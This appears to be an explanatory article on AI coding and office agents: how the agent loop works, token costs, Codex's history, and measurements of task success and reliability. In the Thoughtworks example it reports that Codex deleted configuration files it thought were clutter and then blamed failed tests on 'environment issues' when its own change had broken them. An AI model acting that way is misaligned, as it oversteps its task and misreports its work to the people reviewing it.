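# Delegating work to coding and office agents: reliability, guardrails and runs that never finish

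## What is a coding agent, and what does it mean to hand it a task?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or changing a file, and reading the result. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Jules are examples. A person describes the task in plain language ("invoices dated the 31st crash the billing page, please fix"), and the agent searches the code, edits it, runs the program's tests and reports back. Companies now sell office agents that work the same way on spreadsheets, email and web pages.

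Unlike a simple chatbot, an agent takes actions, and it can keep working for a long time with nobody watching. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) said tasks typically took 1 to 30 minutes. Nine months later, Choi (2026) described a single run of about 25 hours in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*. An agent spends most of a run like that repeating one short procedure.

### The agent loop

A language model only reads and produces text. Separate software, called the harness, assembles what the model reads, runs the commands the model requests and feeds the output back to it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in OpenAI's harness, which Bolin helps build.

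The harness first assembles a prompt, and the user's sentence is a small part of it. Before that sentence, the harness puts OpenAI's standing instructions and a list of the tools the model may call, including a shell tool (for running commands on the computer), a tool for keeping a plan and a web search. It then adds the rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any instructions the user keeps in files, and the name of the working folder.

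The model replies to this prompt with either a tool call, such as a request to run a command, or a message to the user. When the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the request and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole text back to the model. This loop repeats until the model replies with a message that contains no tool call.

A step is one action and its result. A run is one attempt at a task, from the user's instruction to the agent's last action, and its trajectory is the full record of its steps. Suppose a billing program has a function, `add_month`, that moves a date forward by one month, and one of its tests fails. The user asks the agent to fix it. The right-hand column gives a plausible size, in tokens, for the text the model reads each time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Models read and write in tokens, and providers charge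 by the token.

| Model call | Action | Result | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | One failure: a month after January 31 gives an error, since February 31 does not exist | 10,000 |
| 2 | Search the project for `add_month` | `dates.py` defines it and `invoices.py` uses it | 11,000 |
| 3 | Open `dates.py` | The function adds one to the month and keeps the day; a later line turns month 13 into January | 12,000 |
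| 4 | Add a line that cuts the day to the last one in the new month | The harness saves the file | 13,000 |
| 5 | Run the tests | The January test passes, but a December test now fails: the new line looks up the length of month 13 | 14,000 |
| 6 | Move the new line below the change of year and run the tests again | All tests pass | 15,000 |
| 7 | None: a message to the user describing the fix | The run ends | 16,000 |

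The fifth step shows why an agent is useful. The first repair was wrong, the test output exposed the mistake, and the model had that output in its context when it chose the next action. A chatbot that wrote the same repair in one go would have returned code with the December bug.

The basic loop doesn't check that the task is complete, though. The run ended because the model wrote a message instead of another command. If it had reported success after the fourth step, the run would have ended with the bug still there. Bolin calls everything between a user's message and the agent's closing message a turn, and notes that the closing message can also be a question. Some settings, such as Codex's goal mode, add a check after the closing message and can start another turn.

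### Context, and why long runs cost so much

A model's context is the text it reads before each step. In Codex, the model retains nothing between requests, so at step six its only information about step one comes from reading step one again.

This gives a simple rule for cost: the tokens read in a run come to roughly the number of steps times the size of the context. In the example the final context holds about 16,000 tokens, but the seven calls together read 91,000. If the context starts at *C* tokens and each step adds *d*, then *n* calls read

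*nC* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens, and the second term grows with the square of the number of calls. With the figures from the table (10,000 to start, 1,000 more per step), 100 calls read 5.95 million tokens and 200 calls read 21.9 million. Twice the steps, 3.7 times the reading.

Providers reduce this computation with prompt caching, which reuses work from the previous call for text that has not changed. Caching works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, so Codex adds to the end of the context and avoids editing the middle. For the same reason, changing the model, tools or permissions halfway through a run can add a lot of computation. Bolin mentions an early bug in which Codex listed some of its tools in a varying order, which stopped caching from working. When caching works, he writes, the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the length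 of the conversation rather than to its square.

The bill does not fall quite so neatly, because providers discount cached text without giving it away. In May 2025 OpenAI charged $1.50 per million input tokens for a small Codex model, with 75% off for cached ones. At those prices the 100-call run would cost about $8.90 in reading without a cache and about $2.35 with one, and more than nine tenths of the lower sum would still pay for rereading old text. (Prices have changed a great deal since. The proportions are the point.)

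The context also has a maximum size. OpenAI tested the first cloud version of Codex with at most 192,000 tokens, a limit that the agent in the example would reach after some 180 steps. To continue beyond the limit, the harness uses compaction, which replaces the long record with a summary. Users of early versions had to type a command for this. Codex now does it automatically once the context passes a set length, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Users can't read that item, so they can't tell from it which details survived.

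The usual remedy is to keep information in files, which outlast any summary. For the 25-hour run, Choi (who works at OpenAI) kept the specification, the plan, the working instructions and a running log of decisions in four documents that the agent could reopen as needed. The agent built a design tool from an empty folder, using about 13 million tokens to write about 30,000 lines of code. That is over 400 tokens per line, though a line of code itself takes perhaps ten; the rest presumably went on rereading, testing and repair. Choi called the result real and testable but "not perfect or production-ready". This is a single run that the product's seller chose to publish, so it shows that a run of this length can stay coherent but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

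### Supervised and delegated use

People can use the same agent in two ways. In supervised use, a person reads each change or approves each command, and redirects the agent when it strays from the task. In delegated use, the person hands over the whole task and comes back to a finished result. *Autonomous coding agents* (2025), an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, divided the products of the time this way, with Claude Code and Cursor among the supervised tools and Codex, Jules and Devin among the autonomous ones. OpenAI called the two modes "real-time pairing" and "task delegation", and expected them to merge.

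In May 2025, Codex users could not correct an agent in the middle of a task. By September 2026, they could follow a cloud run and steer it from a phone, according to *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026), an announcement on OpenAI's developer forum. Whether a run counts as delegated now depends mostly on what the person does during it.

In *OpenAI Codex*, written on launch day, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes how a user enters a prompt and, about 8 to 10 minutes later, gets a diff, which lists the lines the agent added and removed. The steps in between are messier than the table above suggests, and the Thoughtworks article shows them by printing the log of one such run almost entry by entry.

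A developer asked Codex to make labels such as "Client-Research" and "DeliveryManagement" appear as ordinary words with spaces in an internal web application. Codex spent its first 17 log entries on the project's instruction files, partly because it was looking for `AGENTS.md`, the standard name for a file of directions to agents, and the developer had named the file `AGENT.md`. It then searched the code for phrases like "human readable". Three times it had to narrow the search because a folder of third-party code produced too many results, even though its earlier attempts were in the log. A model does not always use what is in its context. Eventually Codex found an existing function that did nearly the right thing, extended it to handle hyphens and wrote a new test.

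Codex then could not run the tests because it had earlier deleted some configuration files that looked like clutter but that the test command needed. It could not reinstall because the environment had no internet connection. It tried several workarounds and spent time in the unrelated Python half of the project, then submitted its change with a note that the tests had failed because of "environment issues". In fact, two of the tests had failed because the change broke things that worked before. The developer called the fix trivial and thought the agent would easily have made it if it had been able to see the failures.

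A developer watching this run could have questioned the deletion or run the tests on another machine. The developer who delegated it received a plausible change at the end, with a note that accurately reported the failed tests but gave the wrong cause. Delegation saves attention during the run but moves some of the work to the review afterwards. In its launch text, OpenAI told users that it "remains essential" to review all the agent's code by hand before using it.

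### Where delegated runs take place

The most direct place to run an agent is the user's own computer, through a terminal (a window for typed commands) or a desktop app. The agent works on the real files there, normally inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. OpenAI says that by default Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine but can write only in the folder where the user started it, and has no internet access unless the user grants it.

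A cloud run instead uses a container, an isolated computing environment on the provider's servers with its own copy of the project, so the user can shut the laptop. When the agent finishes, its work usually comes back as a pull request, a proposed change that a person can inspect before merging it into the project. A mistake in the code therefore does no harm to the original until someone accepts it. However, the container needs the right tools, in the right versions, before the agent can test anything, and the Thoughtworks run failed over this setup. OpenAI's newer version addresses the problem by letting users set up an environment once and reuse it, according to the September 2026 entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

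Some runs aren't started by a person either. A scheduled task starts at a set time, such as every Monday morning. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, since August 2026 users on some plans have also been able to set a task to start when an event occurs, such as a new Gmail message, a post in a Slack channel or activity on a pull request. Such a task waits if it reaches an action that needs approval.

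One person can also start several agents at once. Each cloud task has its own container, so the agents do not overwrite one another's files. OpenAI recommended from the beginning that users assign several well-defined tasks at the same time. Somebody still has to read every diff, and ten agents running for half an hour produce ten of them.

### Codex from 2021 to 2026

In 2021 OpenAI gave the name Codex to a model that turned plain language into code and powered the original GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool for programmers (Visual Studio Magazine, *The Return of Codex AI*, 2025). That model shares little beyond the name with Codex CLI, the open-source agent for the terminal that OpenAI released in April 2025. The agent's built-in instructions included a warning to the model not to confuse itself with the old Codex "built by OpenAI many moons ago" (Willison, 2025).

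Members of the Codex team told the newsletter Cerebral Valley that the agent grew out of two internal projects. One ran in the terminal and was hardly an agent, because it put relevant material into the prompt and had the model solve the problem in a single reply. The other gathered its own information and worked in its own sandbox. OpenAI later combined the teams.

The cloud version followed on May 16, 2025, as a research preview inside ChatGPT. It ran on codex-1, a variant of OpenAI's o3 model trained on real programming tasks, and reached subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan on June 3. New models then followed every few months. Choi lists GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, and used GPT-5.3-Codex for the 25-hour run in early 2026. He says people began to believe that autonomous coding agents could be reliable when GPT-5.2 came out. By February 2026, OpenAI also had a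 Codex desktop app, and one of its teams had spent five months building an internal product in which Codex wrote every line. The team estimates that this took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, but it had no hand-written version to compare (Lopopolo, 2026, *Harness engineering*).

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app, which also includes ordinary chat and an office agent named ChatGPT Work. The older desktop app became ChatGPT Classic. *ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Classic* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions from Mac users, several of whom were unhappy with the result. OpenAI released a rebuilt Codex Cloud on September 29.

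Codex Cloud changed twice more in the following weeks. On November 25, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *ChatGPT網頁版整合新版Codex！不用GitHub也能直接開發程式* (2026) that people could use it from the ChatGPT website and start a project from scratch without an account on GitHub, the code-hosting service. In early December, it gained its own cloud browser and desktop, so an agent can open and test the program it has just written, according to Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* and DoNews' *OpenAI升级Codex Cloud，新增浏览器与桌面操作能力* (2026). Codex and ChatGPT Work both use the current model family, GPT-6.2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2*.

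"Codex" therefore covers the terminal program, the cloud service, part of the desktop app and an extension for code editors. According to Bolin, all four use the same harness.

### The same loop in the office

Very little in the loop is specific to code. If the harness offers tools for searching a mailbox, changing cells in a spreadsheet or clicking on a web page, the same procedure can produce a budget report. Suppose a manager asks why a department overspent last month. Step by step, the agent finds the accounts in a shared folder, opens the budget, calculates the differences in a spreadsheet, searches the team's messages for an explanation of the largest one, writes a page of text and drafts an email. Each result goes into the context as before, and a long email thread can take up far more space there than test output.

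OpenAI tried this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented as a system with "its own computer" for tasks such as planning a meal and buying the ingredients. Its later office agents use Codex directly. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) described agents that a team sets up once and shares, and that run in the cloud on a schedule or answer requests in Slack. ChatGPT Work, which followed in July 2026, is for individuals as well. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), it can reach mail, calendars, shared drives and customer databases through plugins, and websites through a built-in browser. On a desktop computer, it can also work with the user's own files and programs by clicking and typing. When ChatGPT Work launched, more than a million people were already using Codex for work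 other than software.

Anthropic's counterpart is Claude Cowork, which can also operate a user's computer in the background across several programs. It came to phones and the web on July 7, 2026, two days before ChatGPT Work launched, according to Collab365's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work agent for multi-hour projects*.

In September 2026, OpenAI began offering some subscribers what it calls dots, agents with their own cloud computer that keep working toward a goal between conversations. With a dot, it is harder to say where one run stops and the next begins.

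Office work differs from coding mainly in the feedback the agent gets. The agent that repaired `add_month` got an error message when its first attempt was wrong. But if the agent with the budget report opens last year's budget by mistake, every formula still calculates, every file still saves, and the finished page looks just as good. Many office tasks have no automatic test of success, so the agent can go through the whole loop without any sign that something is wrong.

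Accountants have partial substitutes. OpenAI says its accounting team uses an agent to prepare parts of the month-end close, and that the agent produces working papers with the underlying inputs and "control totals" for a person to review. A control total is a sum that must match a figure from elsewhere, so a missing or doubled entry shows up as a difference. It will catch a lost invoice but not one in the wrong category, which leaves the sum unchanged. A marketing brief or a summary of customer complaints has no such total to check against.

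Code is not always easier to check than office work. A test covers only what its author thought of, and in the Thoughtworks run the tests existed but the agent could not use them. Still, a programmer can often write a test before delegating the work, while someone asking for a campaign brief usually has no comparable check. OpenAI advises new users of ChatGPT Work to start with a task they already know well, such as analyzing a month-end budget variance. A person who has done that analysis many times will notice when the answer looks odd. This advice is less useful to people who delegate the analysis because they could not do it themselves.

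## How often do agents complete the tasks they are given?

At OpenAI in October 2026, agents working without human help finished 46% of the research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours. Benchmark results look much better. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that one model succeeded about half the time at programming tasks of around 12 hours. Much of the current disagreement about agents' reliability concerns the gap between these two results.

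### Research tasks at OpenAI

The first figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how coding agents affect the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed these shares of tasks without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
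| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs (watching a new model while it learns and noticing when something breaks) and 25% for writing inference and serving code (the software that runs a finished model for its users). An average over both is little help in judging whether an agent can do a particular job.

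These lengths are estimates, since OpenAI did not time people on the same tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title as the November one, describes how the company calculated its earlier success rates. An agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It dropped tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. OpenAI presumably used much the same procedure for the November figures.

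If the time estimates are too high, so that a 90-minute job counts as a three-hour one, agents look better at long tasks than they are. Dropping the uncertain cases probably also makes them look better, because agents can check their own work when the outcome is clear, such as a test passing or a job restarting.

The unaided rate understates how often the work got done. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that share had still held in October, a 35% unaided success rate would imply a total above 70%. The true total was probably lower, since agents seem to have needed less help by then. Users can hope for a rate nearer the total if they stay to help, but they get the unaided rate if they leave the agent running overnight.

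OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with a 35% unaided completion rate on tasks of four to eight hours only because a system can meet that definition without succeeding most of the time, and with a person directing it.

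In the September report, staff were most positive about troubleshooting, saying that agents excelled at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning remained a very small share of what agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

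These users are unusual because they work at the company that makes the agent and can spend on a scale few others could. In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used more than $7,000 of tokens a day at public prices. By November, the figure for the heaviest users had reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents now finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks*. The researchers' tasks are also probably harder than most people's, so the 46% could be too high or too low for an ordinary software team.

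### Did the agents improve, or did the tasks change?

The success rate for tasks in the two-to-four-hour band doubled in seven months. Agents may have improved, but people also changed what they delegated during that time, which alone can change the average.

Suppose that researchers delegate only two kinds of work, monitoring (79% success) and inference code (25%). If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to two fifths, the average success rate rises from 36% to 47%. This 11-point rise is about half the improvement OpenAI reported for this band, yet the agents have not improved. The shares are invented, but the direction is realistic because OpenAI saw notable growth between January and August in the use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help, in addition to the research code that had dominated in January.

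As people learn to trust agents with easy work, they start giving them harder work, which pushes the average completion rate down. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect, but a four-hour task delegated in October may well be harder than one delegated in March.

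The net effect could raise or lower the overall success rate. To remove it, OpenAI would have to hold the mix of tasks fixed by calculating each month's success rate for each kind of task and averaging those rates with the same weights every month. A benchmark keeps the mix fixed automatically, since every model gets the same tasks.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP interview with one of the measure's designers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This does not mean that the model can work for that long or needs that long. The 25 hours reported for Choi's Codex run, by contrast, are elapsed time.

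*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that ranged from very short to many hours long. Skilled people who knew the field, but not the particular project, attempted the tasks so that METR could estimate how long each one takes. Twelve models from 2019 to 2025 then attempted the same tasks. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

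P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

The tasks a model can complete reliably can be much shorter than those it completes half the time. If a hypothetical model succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 40-minute tasks, the same curve gives 95% success at about 5 minutes and 99% at under 40 seconds. A person who wants to delegate work without checking it cares about the last two numbers, which nobody can measure well. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, would require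 about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every measured 99% horizon would be zero.

The 50% horizons have also become harder to measure, because models now solve most of the tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January. Soon afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the set contains few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long those take humans instead of measuring it. She advises against taking the number literally. In January she had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she considered that much too low.

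Time horizon estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every task's human time by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

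So the growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon estimate. Cotra estimates that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, and notes signs of a faster recent pace. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a doubling every four months.

Each doubling of a model's time horizon need not be equally difficult, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. A modest improvement can therefore extend a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a large one.

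### The November 2026 update and tasks that need judgment

METR's newest evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tests publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

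In one of the new tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task has an automatic test of success. Companies train models heavily on coding and mathematics by rewarding solutions that a program can check. Such training is much harder when success is poorly defined or takes months to appear, as with the choice of a research direction.

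Two tasks are a narrow basis for general conclusions about judgment, and METR's staff presumably have a high standard for a useful evaluation because they design them professionally. Still, the result fits what OpenAI saw among its own researchers, who gave agents a lot of code to write and very little planning to do. Many ordinary assignments require both coding and judgment. For example, "Find out why customers are leaving and fix it" involves some database queries, which an agent will probably get right, and a judgment about causes, which it may get wrong.

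### Naam's case against the benchmark

METR's graph has been very influential. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs," as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations badly overstate what agents can do at work.

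Naam compares benchmark horizons with horizons based on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. To get the benchmark horizons, he converts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, into a predicted METR horizon. At 80% success, the predicted horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best model of September 1, the predicted horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

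Twelve minutes sounds implausibly short for agents that finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. METR's curve provides a rough check. Drawn through the midpoints of OpenAI's two bands, it gives these lengths:

| Success without intervention | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and three of the four lengths lie outside the range that OpenAI's bands cover. But the October figure at 80% success is close to Naam's, so his number is at least a reasonable reading of the data. Naam also claims that horizons on real work are growing far more slowly than forecast. In the table, the horizon at 80% success hardly grew, while the horizon at 50% grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is similar to METR's pace. His argument about growth is therefore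 much stronger at 80% success than at 50%.

Naam discusses three objections in an addendum. One is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault lies in a system the agent cannot reach, or for a speed-up that isn't possible. Such tasks are common in real work, but benchmark designers try to remove them.

This objection is stronger than it first appears. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a curve as steep as the one for the imaginary model above, that alone makes the 80% horizon six times shorter. If just under 19% of tasks are impossible, the effect accounts for the entire 33-fold gap. Above 20%, no agent could have an 80% horizon. But 19% impossible tasks would shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of less than two, so the objection cannot explain a large gap there.

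In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded half the time on tasks of roughly 2.2 hours, while METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early in the year. Even the bottom of METR's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is more than twice OpenAI's figure. A fixed share of impossible tasks could contribute to this gap. It would also keep the 80% horizon from growing, as in the table, but so would a few kinds of feasible work that agents still do poorly, such as inference code. OpenAI could distinguish between these two explanations by having people attempt a sample of the failed tasks.

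A second objection is that ECI summarizes many benchmarks, and converting it into hours adds an error of unknown size to horizons that are already uncertain. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 33. But the comparison with Opus 4.6 uses a horizon that METR measured directly, without ECI, and it supports the same conclusion. Fithian's finding also weakens the ratio, because going from 12 to 30 minutes multiplies the gap in time by 2.5 but adds very little difficulty, at least on METR's tasks.

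The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so figures from OpenAI and Google leave out the best agents. This could explain why the ratio is 133 when work is compared with the predicted horizon of the best model of the day, but only 33 when each company's work is compared with that of its own models. It can't explain the 33 itself. It is unclear whether Anthropic's staff get much better results. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and Naam complains that the company has published nothing as detailed as OpenAI's data.

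So Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how long a task one can hand over at work, though the factor of 33 is fragile. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the tasks. METR's task descriptions include everything the agent needs, while a colleague's request often relies on earlier conversations. METR also times people who are new to the project. A job that takes a project's regular developer an hour may take a newcomer an afternoon, so the same agent gets a longer horizon on METR's scale than on one based on regular developers.

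### How errors add up over a long run

A simple calculation seems to explain why long tasks go wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, all 100 steps of a task succeed 37% of the time, and half of all runs contain an error by step 69. At 95% per step, fewer than one run in a hundred completes 100 steps without an error, and even at 99.9%, about one run in ten contains an error.

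*On Jaggedness*, an essay on the uneven abilities of AI, applies economists' O-ring model, in which one bad part ruins the whole product, to agents. On this view, an agent that is bad at one step is unreliable, however good it is at everything else. The essay predicts that companies will respond by redesigning work into sequences in which the agent is good at every step.

The calculation correctly gives the chance of a run without errors, but a run can contain errors and still succeed. The agent that repaired `add_month` finished the job after getting its first repair wrong, but that run counts as a failure under the formula.

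To allow for correction, suppose that an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and later notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its mistakes. The chance that no mistake survives 100 steps is then (1 − 0.01(1 − *r*))^100:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Runs with no surviving mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |

The agent makes mistakes equally often in all three rows. A better test suite could therefore improve a long run's chance of success as much as a better model could, though the repairs would take some extra steps. In practice, how often agents recover varies a lot with the kind of failure.

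Steps aren't independent either, and some tasks are easier than others. If an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs in 2% of steps on the other half, its average accuracy is still 99% per step. But it completes 100 steps without an error 57% of the time, more often than if every task had the same error rate, because more of its errors fall in runs that already contain one.

If errors were independent and never corrected, doubling a task's length would square the success rate. OpenAI's figures allow a crude test of this. In October, the success rate was 46% on tasks of two to four hours, so the formula predicts 21% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI reported 35%. For March, the formula predicts 5%, and OpenAI reported 13%. Success falls with length, but more slowly than the formula predicts. The reason may be that some errors are corrected, that tasks differ, or that the longer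 band contains a different mix of work.

Dependence between steps can also make things worse. In the Thoughtworks run, Codex deleted files early on and so lost the tests that would have exposed its later mistakes. When an error removes the agent's means of checking its work, every later error is less likely to be repaired. The office agent that opened last year's budget had no way to check its work in the first place, and for work like that the discouraging first row of the table is the realistic one.

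## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed every time?

The success rates above are averages over many tasks, so they do not show whether an agent that completed a particular task would complete it again. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the mid-range model GLM-5.1 ran the same 32 test cases five times. Its overall score hardly changed, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.9, but 16 of the 32 cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

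Suppose two agents each handle 60% of an airline's refund requests correctly. The first fails whenever the customer has already used part of the ticket, and gets everything else right. The second fails with no pattern. The airline can use the first agent safely by sending partly used tickets to a person. If it uses the second, someone has to check every refund, and two customers with identical claims may get different answers.

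### The Princeton study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton set out to measure such differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and divided reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task end the same way, take similar steps and cost similar amounts. Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when a tool breaks, data arrives in another format or the user words the request differently. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Safety, which they define narrowly, is how often the agent breaks the rules it works under and how much harm results.

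The Princeton team used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

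Every agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of a hurried user (typos, no capitals, "pls"). They also changed the data formats, and simulated timeouts and other faults in a fifth of tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

### One success in five, or five in five

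To score outcome consistency, the researchers take the share *p* of runs that succeeded on each task and average the following quantity over all *T* tasks:

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all its runs end the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. At *p* = 0.8, the score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. The table lists these scores alongside the chances of success in five independent runs.

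| Chance of success per run | Consistency score | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 0.36 | over 99.9% | 33% |
| 50% | 0 | 97% | 3% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 0% |

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in five attempts, but has only a one-in-three chance of succeeding in all five. A salesperson can repeat a demonstration until it works, but a manager who schedules the task for five Mondays in a row needs every run to succeed.

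An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the consistency score means little without the success rate. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the least accurate agent completes 17% of its tasks but scores 0.80 for consistency, higher than most of the others.

Outcome consistency on the dashboard ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Each task is run five times and scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails. If the results are mixed, it scores 0.36 or 0.04. An overall score of 0.87 means 14% to 20% of tasks had mixed results, and 0.55 means 47% to 70% did. Lower scores still circulate because a mistake in the preprint's formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results. The range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, predates the correction.

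### Small gains in reliability

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in every run, but in a different order.

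The gain looks small partly because robustness scores, which make up a third of the overall score, were already between 0.84 and 0.99 and had little room to rise.

Most agents handled timeouts and error messages well. Rewording the request caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a very different web search. On the dashboard, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy when the wording changed. These figures probably exaggerate the effect a little, because the researchers capped the score at 100%, which hides any chance improvement on the reworded tasks while still counting chance declines.

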